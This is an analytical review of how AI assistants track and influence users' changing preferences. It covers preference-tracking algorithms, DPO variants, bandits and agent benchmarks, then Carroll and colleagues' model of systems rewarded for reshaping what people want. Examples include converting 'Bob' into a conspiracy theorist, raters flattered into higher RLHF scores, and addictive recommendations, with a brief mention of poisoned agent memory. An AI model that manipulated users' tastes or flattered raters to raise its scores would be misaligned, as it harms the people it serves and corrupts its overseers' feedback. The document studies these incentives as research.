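The kidney researchers could look for signs of change after everyone had finished, but an assistant that orders someone's dinner has to adjust its next order when the person does something unexpected. Its designers have to decide in advance how large that adjustment should be.

### The simplest tracker

Suppose the diner scores each vegetarian meal. The simplest model is the earlier one of learning a liking from noisy meals, except that her true liking x now takes a small random step every week. Her score is y:

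x(t) = x(t−1) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

The steps w have variance q and the noise v has variance r. The assistant keeps a running estimate of her liking and corrects it by a fraction K of each surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (score − old estimate)

If P is the variance of the assistant's uncertainty just before a score arrives, Bayes' rule gives K = P/(P + r) and leaves a variance of Kr afterwards. The next random step adds q, so in the long run P = Kr + q. Putting the two together gives

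K²/(1 − K) = q/r

The earlier example of a shifting taste had a noise variance of 4 and a step variance of 2, so q/r is 0.5 and K is 0.5. With a step variance of 0.04, q/r is 0.01 and K is about 0.10.

Suppose the assistant estimates her liking for the vegetarian dish at 1 and for meat at 3. One evening she overrides its order, eats the vegetarian dish and scores it 7. If K is 0.5, the estimate rises to 4, and the assistant orders vegetarian the next week. If K is 0.10, the estimate rises only to 1.6, and it orders meat again. She would have to override the order and score the dish 7 four weeks in a row before the assistant switched to vegetarian.

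Either setting can be a mistake. If her liking climbs steadily by 0.2 a week, the fast tracker trails it by 0.2 and the slow one by about 1.9. If her liking never moves, noise makes the fast tracker's estimate vary with a standard deviation of about 1.2, compared with 0.4 for the slow one. *PREFER* (2026) tests a system that summarises product reviews for a simulated user whose interest shifts gradually from one aspect to another. Both versions of the system also lag behind the shift, but the version that picks its evidence partly at random recovers better.

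Both q and r can be estimated from a long enough series of scores. The difference between two successive scores is w(t) + v(t) − v(t−1), so its variance is q + 2r. Neighbouring differences share one noise term with opposite signs, so their covariance is −r. This is because a score pushed up by noise tends to fall back the next week, while a real step has no such tendency. If the differences have a variance of 10 and a covariance of −4, then r is 4 and q is 2.

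Telling the two diners apart takes a long record, though. For the slow-changing diner, the same figures would be 8.04 and −4. The correlation between neighbouring differences is therefore −0.50 for this diner and −0.40 for the faster-changing one, and a year of weekly dinners gives an estimate accurate only to within about 0.1. Comparing scores further apart separates the diners more clearly, because the variance of the difference over k weeks is kq + 2r. At 20 weeks, that variance is 8.8 for the slow-changing diner and 48 for the faster-changing one, but a year has room for only two non-overlapping gaps of that length.

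Even with q and r known exactly, the model separates only lasting changes from temporary variation. News of a better cook, a discovery about her own palate and a weariness of meat all go into q. Slips, one-evening moods and a taste for variety all go into r. The model has no term for endorsement, so if a colleague mocked her until she stopped eating meat, the tracker would follow that change just as it would follow one she had worked towards for years.

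### Discounting old answers or correcting wrong ones

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on pairs of responses in which a person has marked one as better. It makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other, without fitting a separate reward function. If a is the preferred response, b the other one, π the probability that the model gives a response and π₀ that probability before training, the loss for one pair is −log σ(h), where σ is the logistic rule and

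h = τ × (log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b)))

The constant τ is positive, and h serves as the utility gap. Ordinary DPO weights every comparison equally and treats every label as correct. Two methods from 2024 each dropped one of those assumptions.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, discounted old comparisons. If the person made the comparison at time t and the present is T, the loss becomes

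−γ^(T−t−1) × log σ(h)

With γ at 0.95, a value they used in several experiments, a comparison loses half its weight about every 14 time steps.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, kept the preference fixed and assumed that each label has a known probability ε, below one half, of being the wrong way round. If L is the ordinary loss for the pair as labelled and L′ the loss with the labels swapped, their loss is

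((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the possible flips, this equals the ordinary loss on the true label. The true-and-error model divides by a similar factor.

Now take someone who has compared the same two responses 100 times, choosing A 80 times and B 20 times. Either she always prefers A and slips one time in five, or she changed her mind after the 80th comparison. If each method fits the record as closely as it can, it will predict that she chooses A this often:

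| What happened | Her preference now | Ordinary DPO | Discounting, γ = 0.95 | Flip correction, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 slips, spread evenly | A | 80% | about 80% | 100% |
| Changed her mind after 80 | B | 80% | 35% | 100% |

The flip correction gives the right answer for the careless person but a completely wrong one for the person who changed her mind. Measured against her present preference, 80 of her 100 labels are "wrong", all of them old, while the method assumes a single flip rate below one half. Discounting estimates her present preference roughly correctly, but for the careless person it leaves the slips uncorrected, and the 100 weighted comparisons carry only about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones. Only the order of the answers distinguishes the two records, but the flip correction ignores it, and discounting applies a fixed rate whether or not the Bs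 cluster at the end. A developer could combine the two corrections, estimating ε from questions repeated within a session and γ from how fast disagreement grows between sessions.

Each method did well on data built to suit it. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of the labels used to train a small model to write positive film reviews. With the flipped labels, their method reached an average reward of 0.99 and ordinary DPO reached 0.88. Ordinary DPO reached 0.99 with clean labels. By their theory, flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 25 when ε is 0.4.

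Son and colleagues labelled the early part of a dataset with one reward model and the later part with another. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, discounting beat ordinary DPO by up to 20 percentage points, and it did no worse when there was no switch. In another test, they moved survey answers gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting predicted over 60 per cent of preferences correctly, compared with about 55 per cent for ordinary DPO. In one set of experiments, they calculated the discount factor γ from the date of the switch, which a developer working with real users wouldn't know.

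The researchers in both studies created the drift and the noise themselves, so neither study includes a person who changed their mind. Son and colleagues also mention that drift in a real dataset can come from a change in who is answering. Discounting old data treats this the same as people changing their minds. Their method starts from the assumption that present preferences have the most authority, and neither loss function can represent a person's regret about her latest answers.

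Another approach is to compare only judgements made close together. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used recordings of 50 people scoring a game-playing program as it learned. They suspected that people's standards rise, so that wandering earns a good score early and a bad one later. They therefore compared scores only within five-second windows and treated small differences as ties. This removes slow drift in how people use the scale, whatever the cause, but doesn't show that drift occurred. Their evidence for drift is that similar behaviour received very different scores, which careless scoring would also produce.

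### Helping someone who is still learning

Those methods assume that people know what they like when they answer. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts, and the player has to find the best one by playing. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm, and the assistant pulls either that one or another. The person receives the payout, but the assistant never sees it, so it has to work out what she likes from her requests alone.

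If the diner already knows her tastes and makes random slips, the assistant can simply serve whatever she has asked for most often, and the expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however long they continue. If she is still learning her tastes, the same rule can fail permanently. Suppose she tries the vegetarian dish once, on a bad evening. She goes back to asking for meat, the assistant agrees, and neither finds out that she would have liked the vegetarian dish better. Chan and colleagues prove that this lock-in can happen when the person always asks for whatever has the best record so far.

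Their remedy is for the assistant to usually serve her most frequent request, but to serve every dish now and then, less often over time but without ever stopping. The share of wrong dinners falls towards zero as long as she asks most often for the dish with the best average so far.

They also simulated people playing 50 rounds with four arms, each paying 1 or 0. The table shows how much the assistant added to the total payout.

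| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant has the right model of her | Assistant assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with occasional random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that are good or little tried | +2.43 | +1.28 |
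| Plans almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that mistook a learner for someone with settled tastes usually left her worse off than no help at all. The person who switches after every bad payout learns poorly on her own, but she is the easiest to help, because the assistant can tell from each request whether the last payout was good. With the right assistant, her average loss was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy.

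The model can separate learning from error if the assistant knows how the person learns. It can't detect a change of taste, because the payouts are fixed, and the question of endorsement doesn't arise, because there is only one set of tastes to serve. But the remedy involves giving her dishes she didn't ask for. This helps her if tasting a dish only informs her, but if it also changes what she likes, the assistant is shaping the tastes it is supposed to be discovering.

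### Change that depends on what people are shown

Some recommendation systems model users' preferences as random walks that go their own way whatever the system recommends. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, wrote down alternatives based on three effects from psychology. If p is the person's preference, v the item shown, b a personal baseline and g a rate between 0 and 1, the preference changes after each item by

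g(v − p) under mere exposure, where people come to like what is familiar

g(b − p) under hedonic adaptation, where feelings return to their usual level

g|s|(±v − p) under operant conditioning, where s is how surprising the item was

The sign in the last line is plus if the item was better than expected and minus if it was worse. The diner's preference lies on a scale from −1 (meat) to +1 (vegetables), and g is 0.1. Her preference starts at −0.5, and the assistant serves her vegetables every week. Under mere exposure, it crosses zero after four meals, so she now prefers vegetables. Under hedonic adaptation with a baseline of −0.5, it stays at −0.5 whatever she eats.

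The mere-exposure equation has the same form as the random-walk tracker, but it moves the diner's tastes a fraction of the way towards the assistant's menu, whereas the tracker moves the assistant's estimate a fraction of the way towards the diner's score. If the assistant's forecasts of her scores get steadily better, it may have learned her tastes, or her tastes may have moved towards what it serves.

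In simulations, a system that always showed the item with the highest predicted score drew users modelled on mere exposure towards one item and kept them there. With users modelled on operant conditioning, the same system produced cycles in which liking for an item grew until expectations caught up, then boredom set in and liking collapsed. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature, and they tested none of the models on real users. In the experiments they review, exposure raised liking in some cases and lowered it in others. In one, each extra view of a made-up product raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute.

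A platform could separate these effects by choosing at random what to show, because mere exposure makes preferences follow the items shown and hedonic adaptation doesn't. That would distinguish several causes of real change that the random walk treats as one. The equations still don't show whether the person would approve of the change. Curmei and colleagues call it arguably undesirable for a system to change preferences on purpose to improve its own metrics, but that judgement isn't derived from the model.

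### Personal agents when preferences switch

Recent work mostly concerns agents built on language models, which keep written notes about each user. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a user called Kate, who tells her agent that she likes Coke. When it later brings her Coke while she is sleepy, she explains that she prefers tea at such times. The next time it brings tea, she says that she now prefers coffee. An agent that asks questions only when it is unsure will never ask whether she still prefers tea, because its notes contain a clear answer.

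The paper proves this for the case where the agent's notes always seem to settle the matter. An agent that never uses feedback received after acting then makes a number of mistakes proportional to the number of tasks. An agent that updates its notes after the first mistake following each preference switch makes at most about one mistake per switch. The result depends on the agent asking beforehand only when the case seems ambiguous. An agent that checked every tenth time whether Kate still wanted tea would also discover the change, but after a delay and some tiresome questions.

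The experiments used simulated users, 40 for household tasks and 20 for online shopping, whose preferences the researchers replaced halfway through. The agents then faced new tasks without any feedback. These are the percentages they got right:

| Agent | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
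| Learns from corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the switch than an agent with no memory, as the theory suggests. In shopping it improved from 34 to 56 per cent, so an agent can partly track a changed preference through questions alone.

Kate's explanations let the agent distinguish a preference that depends on her state from a new favourite faster than any list of her drinks could. But the proof assumes that corrections are always right. An agent that rewrites its notes after every correction has a K of 1 in the tracker's terms, meaning that it always follows the user's latest statement. If a user with a fixed favourite named the wrong drink one time in ten, the agent would bring the wrong drink about one time in ten for as long as she used it. It would also let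 her latest statement settle whether she endorses a change in preference.

*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) tested both noise and drift. Its agent learns from a right-or-wrong signal which of six tools a user favours for each kind of task, and uses a language model to spot requests that name a tool. The paper compared two ways of learning on 50 simulated users, each making 500 requests. One counts past successes, and the other adds a bonus for tools whose value is still uncertain.

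With clean feedback, the counting version chose correctly 42.2 per cent of the time and the exploring version 45.6 per cent. Flipping a fifth of the feedback lowered both to about 37 per cent. When the researchers instead redrew everyone's preferences halfway through, the counting version fell to 29.6 per cent because it kept relying on old successes, while the exploring version still chose correctly 41.6 per cent of the time. Hiding half of the feedback did less harm than flipping a fifth of it, as their theory predicts, because missing answers slow learning but don't steer it towards wrong choices as flipped answers do.

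Gan and colleagues simulated noise and drift separately, so their results show which method copes better but not whether either can tell noise from drift. No simulated user both changed preferences and made mistakes, although the choice of K matters most for such users. The users also had no view about their own changes.

### Testing more kinds of change

Other test designs from 2026 make finer distinctions. *CAPTURE* (2026) includes sudden changes, gradual changes spread over three to five pieces of evidence, and users who switch back and forth between two earlier preferences. It also includes users with two preferences that are each valid in different settings. The methods being tested receive no label for which kind of case they are given. Overwriting old notes suits sudden changes but could erase the history needed to detect a recurring one.

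In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), about a tenth of the simulated users never change, so researchers can count false alarms, which they couldn't do if everyone drifted. The changes also vary in how openly users signal them. *PEARL* (2026) has three-quarters of its users change quickly and then settle, and in that test its method finished 3.6 points ahead of one that never explores. The paper dismisses endless drift at a constant rate as unrealistic, a view that the panel studies only partly support.

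Agents can make mistakes even when the user announces the change. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) had users revise their instructions partway through a task, and performance dropped much more than in equally long conversations without revisions. Agents often dropped cancelled goals correctly, but in one set of tasks they commonly put a new value in the wrong place. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), an agent that kept an edited summary of one user's tastes recorded that she had given up spicy food and pork. An agent that searched old records did worse with the same user because stale entries crowded out current ones.

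*CAPTURE* comes closest to addressing legitimacy, because its main purpose is to separate real drift from poisoned memory, where someone has planted a false preference in the agent's notes. Only what the user supplied counts as evidence, never the assistant's own words. This rule protects the agent's notes, but not a user who has been deceived. Suppose the diner's colleague lies to her about the kitchen's meat, and she tells her assistant to stop ordering it. The instruction is really hers, so an agent that checks only where it came from has no reason to doubt it. If the assistant asked her why, she would say that the meat was off, and the assistant could at least check that claim.

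## AI systems that influence the preferences they serve

When a diner gives an assistant's meals rising scores, the assistant may have changed the diner's tastes instead of learning them, just as people can come to like something through mere exposure to it. Developers usually train such systems to earn high scores, whichever way the scores are earned. A system can therefore succeed as well by changing what a person likes as by serving what they already like, and changing it may be easier.

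Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of this problem. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step, in which one fixed reward function scores every step. In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, the scores come from a person who can change. The model has five parts:

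- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible states of the person, where each state θ covers everything that affects how they judge an outcome
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ

Any step can be scored using the preferences the person would have in any possible state, even if they live through that step in a different state. For example, someone sober can judge what happens to them when drunk. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps that count. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy scores best in terms of the person's preferences in every state they could reach.

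A modeller could also treat θ as part of the world and keep a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that every objective they consider can take this form if the state includes the whole history. But someone still has to decide whose scores go into that function, and the ordinary notation makes this decision easy to overlook.

### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one if he already is. If the system leaves him alone, he stops being one.

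| Who scores the step | System leaves Bob alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each given by Bob as he is at the start of that step. Leaving him alone earns 10H. Showing him the theories every time costs 100 at first and earns 100 at each later step, for a total of

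−100 + 100(H − 1)

Converting him comes to 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps, converting him comes to 100, compared with 30, so it is the best policy. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over many visits has roughly this objective, because each click depends on the user's preferences at the time.

If the old Bob objected more strongly, converting him would still score higher over a long enough horizon. Even if he scored the first step at −10,000, 113 steps would be enough. The conspiracy theorist could also raise his own scores in reply, and the model has no common scale for comparing the two sets of scores.

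### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Here r(θ, t) is the score that the person in state θ gives to step t, and θ(t) is their actual state at that step. Inaction means a policy of never intervening. Σ denotes a sum over the steps, and the system maximises its expected value.

| Objective | Formula | Rationale | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θ(t), t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
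| Final reward | Σ r(θ(H), t) | People judge best in hindsight | Manufactured approval counts in full |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ(0), t) | The system gains nothing from new preferences that it ignores | Holds people to old preferences, and may change them anyway |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ r(θ, t), averaged over the states the person would be in at t under inaction | People change even without the system | Gives no credit for growth that the system makes possible |
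| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θ(t), t), using only policies under which the person develops as they would under inaction | Rules out influence altogether | Often leaves the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | r(θ(t), t), for the present step only | A system that ignores the future can't profit from shaping it | Some influence pays at once, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(c, t), where c is a state that the designer picks | One state of the person may be the right judge | Someone has to pick c |
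| ParetoUD | Every reachable θ must give the policy at least as high a total as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one θ and worse for none | Nobody the person might become loses | Often only inaction qualifies |

Final reward does worse than real-time reward in Bob's case. Even with a horizon of one step, converting him gets a reward of 100 from the new Bob, while leaving him alone gets 10 from the old one. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because people rate a language model's response after reading it. A response that flatters the rater or hides a flaw can get a higher rating than a better one. They also list RLHF under myopic reward, and they stress that all these comparisons depend on simplifications.

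Initial reward can lock people into the preferences they start with, even though it is meant to remove the incentive to change them. If the developers measure Bob's preferences while he is a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under this objective is to keep him one. If he lost interest by chance, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Measuring his preferences again later may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same.

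Another example, adapted from Parfit, shows a different kind of lock-in. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it until an assistant encourages him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. If the assistant is judged by his initial scores, it should make him a poet and keep him one, even though he no longer has that ambition. The assistant has also changed his preferences, although the objective doesn't reward it for doing so. One could reply that Derek accepted the unhappiness in advance, but he didn't agree that he could never stop.

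Under final reward, the best policy is even stranger. The assistant pushes Derek into poetry and stops pushing at the last step, presumably so that he becomes ambitious again in time to evaluate the whole period.

### When every possible self has a veto

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. In Bob's case, the old Bob scores each showing of a conspiracy theory 110 below being left alone, so even one showing fails the test. The conspiracy theorist Bob could become would lose 200 each time the system held back, but that loss doesn't count, because the rule protects people only from doing worse than they would under inaction. Whenever two possible selves want opposite things from every available action, any departure from inaction is worse for one of them, so the rule forbids it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should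 then ask whether to build the system at all.

The rule can also permit too much. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy because each of Charlie's possible selves scores drinking two units above drinking one. But the fear makes him miserable, and his score for an ordinary day falls from −1 to −5. The test misses this because it compares only how each self scores the two amounts of water, and not a calm Charlie with an anxious one.

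### How far ahead the system looks

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if the person's states develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing. They say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. The definition covers side effects as well as changes that raise the system's score on the objective.

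Their theorem about horizons concerns real-time reward when the person has only two possible states and all outcomes are deterministic. One action, available somewhere the system can reach, moves the person permanently from the first state to the second. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy can earn without it, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all the best policies change the person. This is because the change loses a fixed amount of reward, C, and then gains g per step, so it increases total reward once the horizon H exceeds roughly C/g.

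The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case because he can change back, but the arithmetic is similar. Converting him gains 90 per step and loses a fixed 200, so it produces a net gain once H exceeds 2.2.

Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives and rules out slow methods of influence, but it creates other incentives. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will use it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A system with a longer horizon might stop using clickbait but learn to make people addicted instead.

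Some kinds of influence increase a system's total reward only over intermediate horizons. Suppose the system gets a reward of 1 per step for leaving someone alone. If it influences them, it gets −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Influence gives the higher total for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the lower total for all others. A developer who tested the system only at horizons of 5 and 20 steps would miss the incentive to influence.

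### Same numbers, opposite verdicts

Most people would say the system should leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in another example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Exercise gives her energy, and she then scores being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, though others would call that paternalistic.

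Bob's and Diana's problems have the same states, actions, transitions and rewards, so any rule that uses only these must treat the two alike. If the right answers differ, the rule will get at least one wrong. Boissonnet and colleagues' test for deliberate change had a similar limit, because Anna's music course and Ben's recruitment could produce identical records.

The model leaves out details that might distinguish the cases, such as whether the theories deceive Bob and whether Diana signed up for the trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate the cases, but doubt that developers could include everything relevant in practice. They also point out that a reward function in their model can't directly score the change from one θ to another, so Diana can't express a wish to become more energetic. Adding such preferences would help, but the reward values alone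 still wouldn't show whether a change was legitimate, since a conspiracy theorist may also be glad that he changed. Someone would have to decide whether deception or consent matters.

### What θ leaves mixed together

A person's state θ includes beliefs, moods and tastes, as well as biases in how they answer. θ changes if the system tells the diner truthfully about a new cook, if it lies to her about the meat, if she gets hungry, or if she tires of a dish. The model therefore merges learning, passing states and taste change, which other work on preference change tries to keep apart. It can also include careless mistakes, because methods for learning rewards from behaviour may treat them as preferences.

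If θ includes hunger, constrained real-time reward forbids an assistant from serving breakfast to a hungry person, because she would then stop wanting breakfast, whereas she would have stayed hungry if the assistant had done nothing. It also forbids correcting a false belief that she would otherwise have kept.

Carroll and colleagues agree that changes in appetite and belief generally shouldn't count as changes in reward. They include both in θ because current methods can't reliably separate them from preferences. A designer who could separate out beliefs might score each outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct. An assistant could then gain nothing by lying to the diner about the meat, though it could still gain by changing her tastes.

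### Evidence that AI systems change people

Experiments with real people show that language models can change what users think. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites three. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time when it had the person's basic demographic details. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with help from opinionated language models shifted people's views on policy issues. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that brief dialogues with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

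The last result is the reverse of what happened to Bob, and most people would welcome it. A DR-MDP still counts it as influence, so an objective that rules out influence would also rule out those dialogues.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) cite two older experiments with real social media users. In one, with 689,003 people, changing what Facebook showed users shifted the emotions they expressed, though a sample that large can detect very small effects. In the other, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

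These studies mostly measured opinions, beliefs and moods, and in the persuasion experiments the researchers chose what the AI system would argue for. The results show that AI systems can influence people, but they do not show that a system trained on users' scores will learn to raise those scores by changing users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues consider it an open question whether recommender systems in use have discovered harmful long-term strategies of that kind.

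An experiment could randomly assign people to recommenders with short or long horizons, then offer everyone the same neutral menu a few weeks after the recommendations stop. If the groups chose differently, the recommenders would have had a lasting effect. To tell a change of taste from the discovery of new options, researchers would also need to measure what each group had tried.

### Causing change and blocking it

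Nora Ammann, who judges the legitimacy of a value change by self-determination, warns that an AI system may cause illegitimate changes in what people value. For example, a recommender predicts what people will want, then helps make the prediction true by acting on it. She also warns that a system may obstruct legitimate changes. An objective such as initial reward would do this by design.

Ammann explains the second risk with what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. When people put a value into explicit terms, such as a grade or a step count, they pay more attention to what the measure captures and less to what it misses, so they become worse at noticing that the measure needs correcting. For example, an employer reading job applications might come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm should want more people like that. A system that screens applications by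 the firm's existing criteria would reject the candidate before the employer could learn this. The mechanism is plausible, but Ammann supports it with examples like this one rather than measurements.

Some people deny that the second risk exists. They argue that nobody should want their deepest values to change, only their views about how to serve those values. This assumes that people already know their deepest values, and many don't.

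A more serious difficulty is that avoiding one risk tends to increase the other. An assistant that never suggests unfamiliar music protects its user from manipulation but also keeps her from discovering new genres such as jazz. To choose well, it would have to tell legitimate from illegitimate change in her case, and it may know too little about her to apply Ammann's test.

### Five limits on influence

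Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people and try to set limits. They keep beliefs separate from preferences and treat preferences as layered, from momentary wants up to lasting values. A system should improve the person's well-being as far as it can estimate it, subject to five constraints:

- inner coherence, which limits conflict between the layers, as when extra work to support a family leaves no time for the family
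- reflective endorsement, which limits how much the person regrets what happened when they look back at the end
- bounded influence, which limits how far and how fast their preferences move compared with a baseline
- epistemic integrity, which means that their factual errors shouldn't be expected to grow
- empowerment under uncertainty, which means keeping their options open when the system is unsure what they want

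Epistemic integrity would forbid the lie about the kitchen's meat, which a DR-MDP can't distinguish from news of a better cook. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because a system can manufacture approval. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent that, so much depends on how it measures influence. Kanwal and Tran use

distance between E(θ(t) under the system's policy) and E(θ(t) under the baseline)

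where E is the expected value. Suppose θ runs from −1 to 1 and records how far someone favours one political party over another. Left alone, she would stay at 0. If a system tosses a coin and pushes her all the way to −1 or all the way to 1, her expected position is still 0, and the formula registers no influence. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes, and not just their averages, would fix this.

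The choice of baseline is a harder problem. Kanwal and Tran suggest using minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education, since a tutor who changed nobody would be useless. But a baseline and a tolerance loose enough to allow good teaching may also allow a patient recruiter who relies on praise and repetition and tells no lies. Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the tolerances and the measures of conflict and regret, and say that each choice involves value judgements. Until someone makes those choices, the constraints can't rule out any particular system.

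### Simulated users in a changing society

Tomašev and colleagues studied the risk of holding people back, using 1,000 simulated users who each have a personal assistant. A user's values are a list of numbers, V. The assistant has an estimate of them, M, and society has a set of values, E, that currently work best. At each step,

M moves by λ(V − M)

V moves by α(M − V) + w(E − V)

and V also moves with the user's neighbours and with random exploration. The first line is the simple tracker from the algorithms that follow a moving preference, with λ in place of K. In the second, w is how fast the user adapts to society, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user back towards its estimate. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength".

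If society drifts at a steady rate, and we leave out neighbours and exploration, the user ends up trailing it by this many steps' worth of drift:

(1/w) × (1 + α/λ)

In most of the simulations, w is 0.05 and both α and λ are 0.1. The formula then puts the user 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without an assistant. The assistant's estimate trails the user by 1/λ, or 10 steps, whatever α is. A user who judges the assistant by how accurately it estimates her preferences will therefore not notice that it is increasing her lag.

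After a sudden change in society, the simulated users with an α of 0.5 recovered so slowly that Tomašev and colleagues describe them as trapped. "Trapped" seems too strong, because with the usual values of λ and w, the equations imply that the gap halves about every 89 steps, compared with every 32 steps when α is 0.1. The simulation stopped 120 steps after the change.

Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's pull whenever the user is far from E, and updating its estimate faster. Both remedies require the assistant to know which values suit society best, and both treat fitting in as success. If a society turned to persecuting a minority, a user who kept her old values would count as maladapted under the model. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society can be a moral duty, but their measure of utility does not account for this.

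The main result also follows almost directly from the assumptions, which define alignment strength as a pull towards an out-of-date estimate. A stronger pull is therefore bound to make people slower to adapt when society changes. The simulations calculate how large the delay would be if assistants exerted this pull, but they include no real users, so they can't show whether assistants do.

### Aligning with roles and reasons

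In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than people's preferences, which change and vary with context. They also argue that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. We judge human professionals similarly. A good doctor doesn't frighten Charlie into drinking more water, even if every version of Charlie would score the extra water highly.

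Negotiated standards for AI systems can forbid methods such as deception without first settling which of a person's conflicting preferences is right. They help less when an assistant uses no objectionable method and the preferences still conflict. For example, someone might ask an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later ask it for a burger. A standard that tells the assistant to respect her wishes doesn't settle which request to follow, because both express her wishes. AI systems could also influence the people who negotiate the standards, which would recreate the original problem at the level of a whole society.

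*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems represent why people value things, using "thick models of value" that record how values support one another and what justifies them. By contrast, a ranking that puts career above family looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. With a thick model, a user who says she cares about her health might explain that she means vitality and joy, and an assistant would then not try to maximise her lifespan. Edelman and colleagues hope such models can distinguish changes a person would endorse on reflection from drift under pressure or manipulation.

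Its proponents say the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It also relies on people's reasons, which can mislead, as in the choice-blindness experiments. Ben's recruiters would have given him many reasons to serve their leader. A model of his values could record those reasons accurately and show that they support one another. It would reveal that something had gone wrong only if it also recorded who gave him the reasons and what they kept from him.
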